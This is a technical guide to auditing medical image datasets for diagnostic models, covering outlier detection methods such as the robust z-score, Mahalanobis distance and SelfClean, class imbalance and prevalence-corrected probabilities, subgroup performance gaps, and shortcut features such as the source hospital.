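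The range of pixel values can also reveal faults. CT scanners use a fixed scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0, and values should lie between about −1,000 and 3,000. A slice with the same value everywhere may be a failed scan, or an empty segmentation mask saved in place of the scan. Some X-ray machines store images with black and white reversed and record this in the file header. If whoever converted the files ignored the header, those X-rays will show black bones and white air.

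### The robust z-score

Developers can also calculate a few statistics for each image, such as its average brightness, contrast and sharpness, and look for extreme values. The usual method is to compute a z-score, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and flag anything beyond ±3. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) show in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* why this often fails. In one of their examples, eight of ten numbers are between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. Those two are obvious outliers, but their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91 because they inflate the standard deviation. With ten numbers, no z-score can exceed 2.85, so a cutoff of 3 never flags anything.

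Large datasets have the same weakness if the fault is common. Suppose a software fault has turned 1,000 images in a set of 10,000 completely white, with a brightness of 255, and the other 9,000 have a mean brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 15. The white images would have a z-score of 2.8 and pass.

The robust z-score replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median:

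0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

In a normal distribution the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, so the factor puts the score on the same scale as an ordinary z-score. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging scores above 3.5 or below -3.5. The two outliers in their list score 25.9 and 26.3, and the 1,000 white images would score 7.7.

If the example collection has a median brightness of 120 and a MAD of 10, an image with a brightness of 200 scores 0.6745 × 80 / 10, or 5.4. Images with a brightness below 68 or above 172 exceed the limit of 3.5. If brightness followed a normal distribution, about 5 in 10,000 images would exceed the limit by chance. Skewed measurements, such as file size, produce many more false alarms, and taking logarithms first often helps.

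The two hospitals need separate calculations. Suppose hospital A's images have a median brightness of 116 and a MAD of 6.4, and hospital B's have a median of 165 and a MAD of 10, which would give roughly the overall figures above. The common limit would flag about 800 of hospital B's 2,500 images only because that hospital's images are brighter. The image with a brightness of 200 scores only 2.4 when compared with hospital B's own images. The common limit would also miss faults at hospital A, where an image with a brightness of 160 scores 2.7 against the whole collection but 4.6 against its own hospital.

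### Looking at samples

A brightness check can miss a well-exposed knee X-ray that doesn't belong in the collection, but a person would recognise it at once. Developers can make a page of 100 random thumbnails for each combination of hospital and label, which comes to four pages for the example collection. If 3% of a group are images of the wrong kind, its page has a 95% chance of showing at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Sorting the thumbnails by brightness or shape probably helps. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe an experiment in which students spotted the outlier in a list of ten numbers much more reliably when the list was sorted.

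Software can also group similar images, so that people review groups instead of single pictures. *PhenoLIP* (2026), which trains a model on medical images and text, used this method to remove icons, charts and logos. The researchers sorted the images into 20 clusters, looked at ten images from each, and discarded the clusters that were mostly icons, charts or logos. This also discards any good images in those clusters, so clinical experts separately judged 500 random images, and the researchers compared the filter's decisions with theirs.

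### Distances between images

Some images are unusual only in how their measurements combine. Suppose that developers measure the brightness of the upper and lower halves of each X-ray, express both in standard deviations from the mean, and find a correlation of 0.9. An image that is two standard deviations above the mean in both halves is simply bright. An image that is two above in the upper half and two below in the lower half is odd, although neither value alone would attract attention. The Mahalanobis distance D takes this into account:

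D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

x is the list of measurements for one image, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. For two standardised measurements a and b with correlation r, the right-hand side becomes (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²). The bright image has a distance of 2.1 and the odd one has a distance of 8.9.

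The formula doesn't work on raw pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values, so Σ would have about 1.26 billion different entries to estimate from 10,000 images. *MMDCP* (2025) explains that with so many measurements and so few samples, Σ has no inverse, so the distance can't be calculated. Pixel values are also poor measurements because thousands of them change if a patient stands two centimetres further to the left, even though nothing medically relevant has changed.

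Developers compare images by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes from each image. These lists can be too long to use directly, and *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes earlier work that averaged neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 remained. On *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks for detecting images unlike the training data, the Mahalanobis distance between embeddings ranked fourth among the methods tested. Its results vary between networks, partly because it assumes that embeddings follow a normal distribution. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the magnitude of embeddings varies in ways this assumption does not predict, and rescales them to correct for the variation.

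### How SelfClean works

Embeddings from a network trained on everyday photographs may not capture important differences between X-rays. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2024) describes SelfClean, which trains a network on the dataset itself, including its faults, and uses that network's embeddings to look for three problems.

1. Train an encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, without using the labels. In the training method that worked best, DINO, two copies of the network receive different crops and colour variants of the same picture, and one copy learns to match the other's output. To do this it has to capture what the variants have in common, which is mostly the content of the picture.
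2. Compute an embedding for every image. The distance between two embeddings is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. Rank irrelevant images by single-linkage clustering. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. Images that join the main group last go to the top of the list.
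4. Rank near duplicates by sorting all pairs of images by distance, closest first.
5. Rank label errors by comparing the distance to the nearest image with the same label and the distance to the nearest image with a different one.

For example, step 3 might be given six X-rays at positions 1, 2, 4, 5, 12 and 13 on a line, where the first four show chests and the last two show knees. The program merges 1 with 2, 4 with 5 and 12 with 13, then joins the two chest pairs across a gap of 2. The knees join last, across a gap of 7, so they go to the top of the list. A method that measured only the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour would miss them, because each knee has another knee beside it.

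The score in step 5 is

d<sub>other</sub>² / (d<sub>same</sub>² + d<sub>other</sub>²)

and a low value is suspicious. If an X-ray labelled negative is 0.20 from the nearest other negative and 0.05 from the nearest pneumonia image, it scores 0.06. With the distances swapped it would score 0.94. Repeated patients can hide an error from this method. If the same patient's next X-ray has the same wrong label and is only 0.01 away, the score rises from 0.06 to 0.96. In a collection with 2.5 images per patient, developers should measure distances only to images of other patients.

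Gröger's team tested SelfClean by planting faults in 5% of several datasets. When they mixed X-rays into skin photographs, SelfClean ranked the X-rays first almost perfectly. Near duplicates in a collection of X-rays were much harder to find. For rotated, flipped and blurred copies, AUROC was 0.985 but AUPRC was only 0.004, because unrelated pairs vastly outnumber copies and X-rays of the same body part look alike. The team suspects that the original collection also contained some duplicates, which the test would have counted as false alarms.

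### Testing the methods against human judgement

For CleanPatrick, Gröger and colleagues used real faults instead of planted ones. They took all of Fitzpatrick17k, the skin photograph collection from which Abhishek's team had removed 31% of the images. On a platform that screens its users for medical knowledge, 933 people gave 496,377 yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether a picture belongs in a dataset of skin conditions, whether two pictures are near duplicates, and whether a label is clearly wrong. Each item received ten answers on average, and a statistical model gave more weight to answers from people who seemed more reliable. The team set the cut-offs using three dermatologists' judgements of 400 items for each question.

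The result was 4% irrelevant images, 21% near duplicates and 32% wrong labels. The irrelevant images included laboratory equipment, diagrams, and skin photographs too blurred or too close to show the condition. The dermatologists agreed with the crowd on 96% of items when checking for irrelevant images and near duplicates, but on only 67% when checking labels. A majority of them judged only 33 of the 400 labels they checked to be clearly wrong, so the 32% figure is probably much too high.

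The table gives results for some of the methods. Isolation forest picks one dimension of the embedding at random, splits the images at a random value along it, and repeats this until each image is alone. Unusual images end up alone after fewer splits.

| Problem | Method | Confirmed among the first 100 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant images (3.7% of images) | Isolation forest | 39 | 0.77 |
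| | SelfClean | 52 | 0.67 |
| Near duplicates | Perceptual hash | 36 | 0.51 |
| | SelfClean | 100 | 0.92 |
| Wrong labels (32.3% of images) | Confident learning | 34 | 0.48 |
| | SelfClean | At most 35 | 0.58 |

Irrelevant images are easy for people to recognise but still hard for software to detect. SelfClean does better at the start of its list, but after 1,000 images isolation forest has found 181 of the dataset's 613 irrelevant images and SelfClean 131, so even isolation forest misses 70% of them. A blurred photograph of skin may be too similar to the other photographs of skin for the software to pick it out.

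SelfClean's clearest success was in finding near duplicates, as all of its first 1,000 pairs were real. The test may favour it somewhat, because the team used embeddings from a similar network to choose which pairs people would judge. The team therefore checked 450 other pairs that competing methods rated as very similar. None of the 300 pairs from methods that compare pixels were duplicates, but the 150 pairs from another network included 17 duplicates that the original search had missed. Adding these pairs to the test hardly changed SelfClean's score.

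No method's first 100 images contained noticeably more wrong labels than a random sample would. This may be partly due to the crowd's judgements, which the methods had to match. Developers with a similar dataset should therefore rely on an expert audit to check labels and use SelfClean mainly to find duplicates.

SelfClean also has an automatic mode, which uses the distribution of scores to estimate how many images to flag. On Fitzpatrick17k it flagged less than 1% of images as irrelevant, less than 1% as mislabelled, and 14.8% as near duplicates. It missed most of the images that the crowd had judged irrelevant, so a dataset that passes an automatic check may still contain hundreds of them.

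### What automatic deletion removes

Fluid-filled lungs appear white on an X-ray, so an image with a brightness of 200 may be badly exposed or may show one of the sickest patients in the collection. A script that deletes every image above a brightness limit can't distinguish between the two. Gröger and colleagues warn in their review of six skin datasets that correctly labelled images of unusual forms of disease, such as a melanoma without pigment, may look like label errors. Nobody should overrule a label established by biopsy by looking at the photograph.

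Images of unusual anatomy are also at risk of being deleted. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tests models that answer questions about medical images on rare but real anatomy, and reports critical weaknesses in them. Deleting the few images of such anatomy from a training set would leave a model with even less to learn from.

Small groups of patients also look like outliers because they are small, as with Hospital B's bright images. *FairOD* (2020), which proposes a method to reduce this bias, shows that a detector flags a larger share of a minority group as the majority grows relative to it. Separate limits for each group help, but *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) notes that they can't protect subgroups hidden within a group. Its simulations also show that detectors can be unfair when a group's data do not fit the detector's definition of an outlier.

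Deleting images can distort a dataset even when every deleted image is poor. *Retinograd-AI* grades whether retinal images from patients with inherited eye diseases are good enough to use. It passed 93.1% of images from patients with a faulty *PRPH2* gene but only 27.1% of those from patients with a faulty *RDH12* gene. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, removing the rejected images would cut the *RDH12* share from 50% to 23%. It also passed 39% of images from children under 15 and 82.5% of those from patients aged 30 to 50. The average share of each patient's images that passed was 67.7% for Asian and mixed patients and 80.2% for White patients.

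Excluding faulty brain scans can also skew which patients remain in a dataset. Researchers usually exclude scans in which the patient moved too much, but Peverill, Russell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Balancing Data Quality and Bias* that movement is related to many characteristics of the children scanned. In *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI*, children whose scans met even a lenient movement limit tended to be older and, among autistic children, to have milder symptoms, though the differences were small.

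A model trained and tested only on good images will still be given poor ones in the clinic. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of software that screens for diabetic eye disease, reports that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable, with cataracts and small pupils among the causes. In one study the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%, so the software rejected at least a fifth of the images the ophthalmologist accepted.

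### Reviewing the suspects

The safest rule is that software may flag an image but only a person may remove it, and that the reviewer records the reason. Suppose that the checks on the example collection flag 150 images, and reviewers sort them as follows:

| Finding | Images | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged file | 20 | Replace from hospital A's original release if possible, otherwise remove |
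| Not a chest X-ray | 22 | Remove |
| Too blurred or badly exposed to read | 31 | Remove from training and count by hospital and label |
| Impossible age or date | 14 | Blank the value and keep the image |
| Sound X-ray of an unusual patient | 63 | Keep |

Automatic deletion would have removed 77 usable images along with the 73 faulty ones. If 24 of the 63 images of unusual patients are labelled as pneumonia, the label is almost four times as common in that group as in the whole collection, so deleting the group would have removed a disproportionate number of pneumonia cases.

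Reviewers don't always agree on which images are irrelevant. In MED-NODE, a set of 170 skin photographs, at least two of three experts would have removed eight images, but all three agreed on only three of those. Gröger's team removed an image only if the decision was unanimous, which is a sensible default when images are hard to replace. Non-specialists did about as well as experts in two of the three datasets where the team compared them, so they can pick out irrelevant images such as knees and logos, but a radiologist should review images that might show an unusual patient.

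For each flagged image, the record should include the file name, the check that flagged it, the score, the reviewer's decision and the reason. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend keeping outliers whose cause remains unknown, and running the analysis with and without the doubtful ones to see whether they change the results. For a diagnostic model, this means training it once with the doubtful images and once without them, then comparing the results on the same test images.

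Removing images from the test set calls for more caution, because the images that a network flags as unusual tend to be ones that a diagnostic model would get wrong. Gröger's team recommends training the SelfClean encoder only on the training set, having people confirm every suspected problem in the test set, leaving the test labels unchanged, and reporting how many problems were found. If the finished model will receive blurred X-rays in the clinic, blurred X-rays should stay in the test set, and the model should be scored on them separately.

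## Class balance, prevalence and patient groups

After removing faulty images, developers can count the rest by diagnosis and patient group. These counts matter more than the total, because a collection of 10,000 X-rays may include only a few dozen young patients with pneumonia.

### What to count

The basic count covers images and patients in each class, separately for each hospital. In the example collection it might look like this:

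| | Patients | Patients with a pneumonia image | Images | Images labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 3,000 | 250 | 7,500 | 400 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 200 | 2,500 | 600 |

Hospital B supplies 60% of the pneumonia images but only 44% of the patients with such images, because it X-rayed those patients more often. The number of patients is a better measure of how varied the cases are than the number of images. Label errors also affect all of these counts, and the expert audit put the true number of pneumonia images nearer 830 than 1,000.

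The developers then repeat the count by age band and sex, for the test set on its own. A test set with a fifth of the patients might contain:

| Age | Images | Labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 400 | 12 |
| 40 to 64 | 700 | 46 |
| 65 and over | 600 | 70 |
| Not recorded | 300 | 72 |

If the model finds 9 of the 12 pneumonia images from patients under 40, its sensitivity in that group is 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 47% to 91%. Splitting these 12 images by sex would leave about six in each group, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. Measuring a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten percentage points requires about 62 patients with the disease (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1²), and measuring it to within five points requires about 246.

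Large public datasets can fall far short of this for a rare finding. Rafferty and Rajan had only 48 images of pneumothorax from PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They put a tenth of the patients in the test set, so it would contain about five of these images. Each one would change the measured sensitivity by about 20 percentage points.

### How prevalence changes the scores

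A model that labels every image negative finds no pneumonia, but its accuracy is 90% in the example collection, 94.7% at hospital A and 76% at hospital B.

On unbalanced data, trained models can do little better than always predicting the most common class. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, describe a mammography dataset on which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while always predicting the more common class gave 97.68%. *RadSight* (2026) reports that a model for reading radiology images, trained on the original, unbalanced data, reached 83.75% overall accuracy but recognised only 30% of positive cases and missed four diseases entirely.

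Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem, but a doctor cannot tell from them alone how much to trust a positive result. The table shows results for a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in three groups of 1,000 patients. The last column, F1, combines PPV with sensitivity.

| Prevalence | Diseased patients | Found | False alarms | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.90 |
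| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.15 |

The model is the same in every row, and its accuracy is 90% each time. Only the mix of patients differs.

### Balanced datasets and real clinics

Many public datasets have classes of nearly equal size because their makers chose the images that way. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) notes that earlier studies of cervical cell images either used collections that were close to balanced by design or merged the classes into two. If a model with a positive predictive value of 90% on a balanced collection were used in a screening clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, eleven of every twelve positive results would be false.

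Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how changes in class prevalence affect models on 30 public medical image tasks. They tested each model on a balanced set, then on sets in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. Accuracy differed by up to 18 points between the balanced and imbalanced sets, and F1 by up to 0.46. Decision thresholds tuned on the balanced set no longer worked well on the imbalanced ones. Of the 53 papers they reviewed that had used these datasets, only one mentioned adjusting the model's probabilities.

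A balanced test set is still useful for measuring sensitivity and specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, developers would have to collect about 6,200 patients to get 62 with the disease, whereas a balanced set needs only 124 patients. They can then calculate PPV from the measured sensitivity and specificity and the clinic's prevalence.

This works only if the patients in each class resemble those at the clinic, and often they don't. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), a model's AUROC fell from 0.707 to 0.624 for pneumonia and from 0.811 to 0.666 for cardiomegaly when the test compared patients with and without the finding who had similar clinical contexts. A doctor usually has to tell apart patients who arrive with the same complaint, which is harder than telling the sick from the obviously well. If a dataset's negative class consists of healthy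 volunteers, the measured specificity would be higher than in a clinic, whatever the prevalence.

### Four ways to rebalance the training data

Many developers balance the classes before training. Suppose the training split of the example collection has 800 pneumonia images and 7,200 negatives.

| Method | What the developers do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Class weighting | Count each pneumonia image nine times in the loss | A few wrong pneumonia labels gain a lot of influence |
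| Undersampling | Keep 800 random negatives and drop the other 6,400 | The model sees far fewer healthy patients |
| Oversampling | Show each pneumonia image nine times | The model may memorise the repeated images |
| Synthetic cases | Generate 6,400 new pneumonia cases | The new cases may not look like real disease |

The best-known way to make synthetic cases is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique. It takes a case x from the rare class, picks one of its five nearest neighbours x′ in the same class, and places a new case at a random point between them:

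x<sub>new</sub> = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

If one patient is 50 years old with a 20-millimetre tumour, the neighbour is 60 with a 30-millimetre tumour, and λ is 0.3, the new patient is 53 with a 23-millimetre tumour, which is plausible. Applying the same formula to the pixels of two X-rays produces a double exposure with two sets of ribs, so developers who want synthetic images generally need a different kind of generator.

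Whichever method they choose, developers must split the data first and rebalance only the training set. Intharah's team drew 300 published applications of SMOTE at random and estimated that 37% had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. Plain oversampling before the split puts copies of the same image in both the training and test sets, which is severe data leakage. Resampling before the split also gives the test set an artificial prevalence.

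### Does imbalance have to be corrected?

A diagnostic model normally gives a probability, and where the disease is rare, even a sick patient may correctly get a probability below 0.5. Developers can then lower the threshold for a positive result without changing the data. The usual argument for rebalancing, that a model trained to make few errors can do well by ignoring a rare disease, applies to models that must answer yes or no.

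*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compares resampling the training data with lowering the decision threshold. It uses logistic regression to predict ovarian cancer from age and two ultrasound measurements in 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE raised sensitivity to about 70% and lowered specificity to about 75%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

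The one difference was that the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk. The calibration intercept, which is 0 when the average prediction is right and negative when predictions are too high, was 0.06 for the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after rebalancing. An intercept of −1.5 means that the predicted odds are about 4.5 times too high, so a woman whose risk is really 10% would be told 33%.

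The class ratio predicts an error of about this size. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, so balancing the classes multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.2 and raises the log-odds by ln 4.2, or 1.44. The simulations in the same paper fit this pattern. When 10% of simulated patients had the disease, the typical intercept after rebalancing was −2.1 or lower (−ln 9 is −2.2), and at 1% it was −4.5 or lower (−ln 99 is −4.6). Rebalancing did not improve the median AUROC in any of the 24 simulated settings.

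Inflated probabilities matter because doctors set referral thresholds by weighing missed cancers against unnecessary referrals. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary referrals for each cancer found. A doctor who applied it to the rebalanced ovarian models would make many more unnecessary referrals than intended. At thresholds of 30% and above, using those models was worse than referring nobody.

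These findings concern logistic regression with a few measurements, and a neural network trained on images might behave differently. Imaging studies so far give rebalancing little more support. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, removed abnormal X-rays from MURA until there was one for every five normal ones, then trained two large networks. The table gives the networks' average AUROC over five runs.

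| Network | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | Class weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 0.866 | 0.847 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.860 |

Undersampling made results worse, while oversampling and weighting changed almost nothing. Chen's team still recommends oversampling and weighting for powerful models because F1 improved in several of their tests. On the X-rays, the largest gain in F1 from either method was 0.005, which is smaller than the variation between runs. The team did not measure whether the predicted probabilities were still accurate.

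The paper also shows how checking PPV against prevalence can expose a mistake. It lists 333 abnormal and 1,667 normal X-rays in the test set. At DenseNet-169's sensitivity of 64.4% and specificity of 93.3%, the PPV should be about 66%, but the paper reports 90%. That PPV and the reported accuracy of 79.5% both fit a test set that was about 48% abnormal. The PPV, F1 and AUPRC values therefore probably apply to a nearly balanced test set, while the AUROCs are unaffected.

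In other studies of X-rays and scans, rebalancing also mostly moved the threshold. Balancing the training data for *RadSight* raised the share of positive cases it recognised from 30% to 72%, but its ability to rank cases stayed about the same. *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet* (2025) tried oversampling and synthetic cases for the rare diseases in ChestX-ray14. Scores for those diseases rose slightly, but the average AUROC over all diseases fell.

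Intharah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about tabular data, for which researchers have published dozens of variants of SMOTE. In the papers that proposed these variants, they beat plain SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. In independent tests, the gains shrank when the models were strong and the thresholds well chosen.

Rebalancing may still help training run smoothly when a disease is very rare. Networks usually learn from small batches of images, and 72% of batches of 32 would contain no diseased patient at a prevalence of 1%. Developers who oversample for this reason should compare the result with ordinary training and a tuned threshold, and then correct the model's predicted probabilities.

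### Correcting the probabilities

The correction works on odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

corrected odds = model's odds × (clinic's prevalence odds / training prevalence odds)

A model trained on balanced classes gives an X-ray a score of 0.80, which is odds of 4. Correcting this for a clinic with a prevalence of 10% means dividing by the training odds, which are 1, and multiplying by the clinic's odds, which are 1/9. The result is odds of 4/9, or a 0.31 probability of disease. At a prevalence of 1%, the same score would mean a probability of about 0.04.

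The formula assumes that the disease looks the same in both places and that only its frequency differs. It also assumes that the model's probabilities were accurate at the training prevalence, which is often untrue of neural networks. SMOTE breaks the first assumption because it changes how the diseased cases look. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested models built from decision trees, found that the correction repaired the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE. The damage grew steadily with the amount of oversampling.

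Godau's team therefore adjusts the scores using labelled images from the development data. Their method divides each raw score by one fitted number and adds another fitted number for each class. It weights each class by its expected share at the clinic divided by its share in the development data. This cut wrong decisions by an average of 25% compared with unadjusted scores. The method needs an estimate of the clinic's prevalence but no labelled images from the clinic, and it still worked when the estimate was slightly off.

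Developers are responsible for estimating the prevalence at a third hospital, and the example collection can't supply that estimate. Its 10% prevalence is a weighted average of hospital A's 5.3% and hospital B's 24%, and the third hospital may resemble neither. That hospital's own records are a better source.

### Results by age and sex

An overall score can also hide differences between groups of patients. Rafferty and Rajan trained the same type of network on three chest X-ray collections and tested it separately by sex and age. They averaged the scores over six labels and used one threshold per label for all patients.

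| Group | CheXpert: share, AUROC, F1 | ChestX-ray14: share, AUROC, F1 | PadChest: share, AUROC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.4%, 0.798, 0.635 | 45.4%, 0.901, 0.702 | 52.9%, 0.913, 0.751 |
| Men | 65.6%, 0.853, 0.791 | 54.6%, 0.933, 0.788 | 47.1%, 0.958, 0.784 |
| Under 40 | 19.1%, 0.597, 0.436 | 31.8%, 0.851, 0.622 | 6.3%, 0.682, 0.339 |
| 40 to 64 | 48.6%, 0.883, 0.772 | 56.3%, 0.938, 0.839 | 31.1%, 0.966, 0.720 |
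| 65 and over | 32.3%, 0.746, 0.557 | 11.9%, 0.612, 0.470 | 62.6%, 0.824, 0.702 |

The lowest F1, 0.339, is for PadChest patients under 40, the smallest group. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance closely follows each group's share of the data. Much of the table fits this, but in PadChest women are the majority and still score lower than men. PadChest patients aged 65 and over also score lower than the middle age group, although they make up 62.6% of the images and the middle group is half that size.

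### Group size and other explanations

Differences in prevalence are another possible explanation for the gap between age groups. F1 drops when a disease is rarer, even if the model is equally good, and young people have less heart and lung disease. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that 15.4% of older patients in CheXpert have cardiomegaly, compared with 10.3% of younger ones. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that accuracy also shifts with prevalence, because specificity is usually higher than sensitivity. Prevalence cannot explain the whole gap for PadChest's young patients, since their AUROC is also far below that of the middle group. However, that AUROC is very uncertain, because a tenth of the PadChest images is about 2,080, of which about 130 would show patients under 40, and only a few of those would have any given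 disease.

Differences between hospitals can also look like differences between patient groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared the AUROC of 117 chest X-ray models across race groups. When they pooled the hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between the groups for 40 models. No model showed a significant difference within MIMIC-CXR or within CheXpert, the two collections that record race. Small differences could still exist, because in MIMIC-CXR a typical test would have missed an AUROC gap of less than about 0.08. In the example collection, a comparison by age should also stay within hospital A, since hospital B's patients are older, have more pneumonia and mostly lack a recorded age.

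Using a single threshold for all patients can also produce gaps between groups. Within MIMIC-CXR, the race groups with the highest and lowest false alarm rates typically differed by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and the difference was significant for 107 of the 117 models. Among patients under 40, the typical model raised 13 false alarms per 100 such X-rays for Hispanic patients and 28 for White patients. It also detected 50% of the Hispanic patients' findings, compared with 70% of the White patients'. Hispanic patients' scores were lower overall, so the same threshold was stricter for them. Pretraining networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each race group did not narrow the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining, although they did not test whether separate thresholds would help.

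The results for age were different in the same study. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age bands for 64 of the 117 models, so some of the gaps that Rafferty and Rajan found are probably real differences in how well a model ranks the images.

Comparisons between groups, like confidence intervals, need resampling by patient. Lotfinia's team shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference was due to chance, and then tested for gaps in the false alarm rate. They found a "significant" gap 52% of the time when they treated every image as independent, compared with 5.2% when they resampled whole patients.

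*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of group size by varying it while holding other factors fixed. The researchers built training sets from one archive of skin images, ranging from no women to only women, always with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. They tested every model on the same balanced images. Models trained on mostly male data did better on men, and the basic model did equally well on both sexes when trained on balanced data. Performance by age did not follow the training mix. The models did best on patients aged 50 or under, even when those patients made up only 5% of the training images. The researchers ran no significance tests, but the pattern held across three kinds of model.

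Models thus performed best for young patients on skin lesions but worst for them on chest X-rays, so the effect of age must depend partly on the disease and how it looks at different ages. Matching the training data to the patients does not guarantee equal results. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex* (2024), software that outlines organs on CT scans could do better on women's kidneys after training on men's scans.

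Some groups of images on which a model performs poorly do not correspond to any metadata column. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) grouped images by their embeddings and found a group of 721 negative and 17 positive skin images on which the model was right only 5% of the time, so it must have called nearly all the negatives positive. On chest X-rays, the same method found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most were near 90%. Comparisons by recorded characteristics such as age and sex had missed them. Developers who find such a group can look for what its images have in common, then count similar images in the training set.

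## Checking whether the source of an image gives away its label

In the example collection, a rule that calls every image from hospital B pneumonia and every image from hospital A negative matches the labels of 600 of the 1,000 pneumonia images and 7,100 of the 9,000 negatives. Its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 79%, although it uses no information about the lungs. The rule would be useless at a third hospital. The source hospital is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label within one dataset but has nothing to do with the disease.

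Shortcuts arise when diseased and healthy images differ in something besides the disease. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a cancer clinic and a general hospital whose patients differ in how ill they are, so a model might learn to recognise the clinic's scanner. In CAMELYON17, a set of lymph node slides, one hospital's slides look pink and another's more purple. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a model could learn to tell the hospitals apart instead of the tissues if the first mainly did check-ups and the second treated cancer. Age can also be a shortcut, because a network can estimate it from a chest X-ray.

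A network usually learns some of the disease and some of the shortcut. Suppose that a model has an AUROC of 0.75 within either hospital, and that it also scores every image from hospital B above every image from hospital A. The AUROC for the whole collection then combines four kinds of pair:

| Pneumonia image from | Negative image from | Pairs (millions) | Pneumonia image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
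| B | A | 4.26 | 100% |
| A | A | 2.84 | 75% |
| B | B | 1.14 | 75% |
| A | B | 0.76 | 0% |
| All | All | 9.00 | 80.5% |

The model's pooled AUROC of 0.81 is higher than its AUROC at either hospital, so developers should score it on each source separately as well as on the pooled data.

### Comparing the label with every metadata field

The simplest test needs no model. Developers take each metadata column, such as hospital, scanner, view, sex, age band or year, and count the positive and negative images for each value. They can also treat the column as a score, as in the check on missing ages. In the example collection, the hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.69.

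Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, published such counts for PadChest, whose X-rays come from machines by two makers. These are the training images:

| Finding | Maker | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Imaging Dynamics | 29 | 34,654 | 0.08% |
| Pneumothorax | Philips | 219 | 34,220 | 0.64% |
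| Cardiomegaly | Imaging Dynamics | 3,034 | 31,649 | 8.7% |
| Cardiomegaly | Philips | 3,190 | 31,249 | 9.3% |

Pneumothorax is nearly eight times as common on the Philips images, and labeling every Philips image as pneumothorax would find 88% of the cases at a specificity of 50%. Cardiomegaly, however, is about equally common in both sets of images, so developers have to repeat the comparison for every label.

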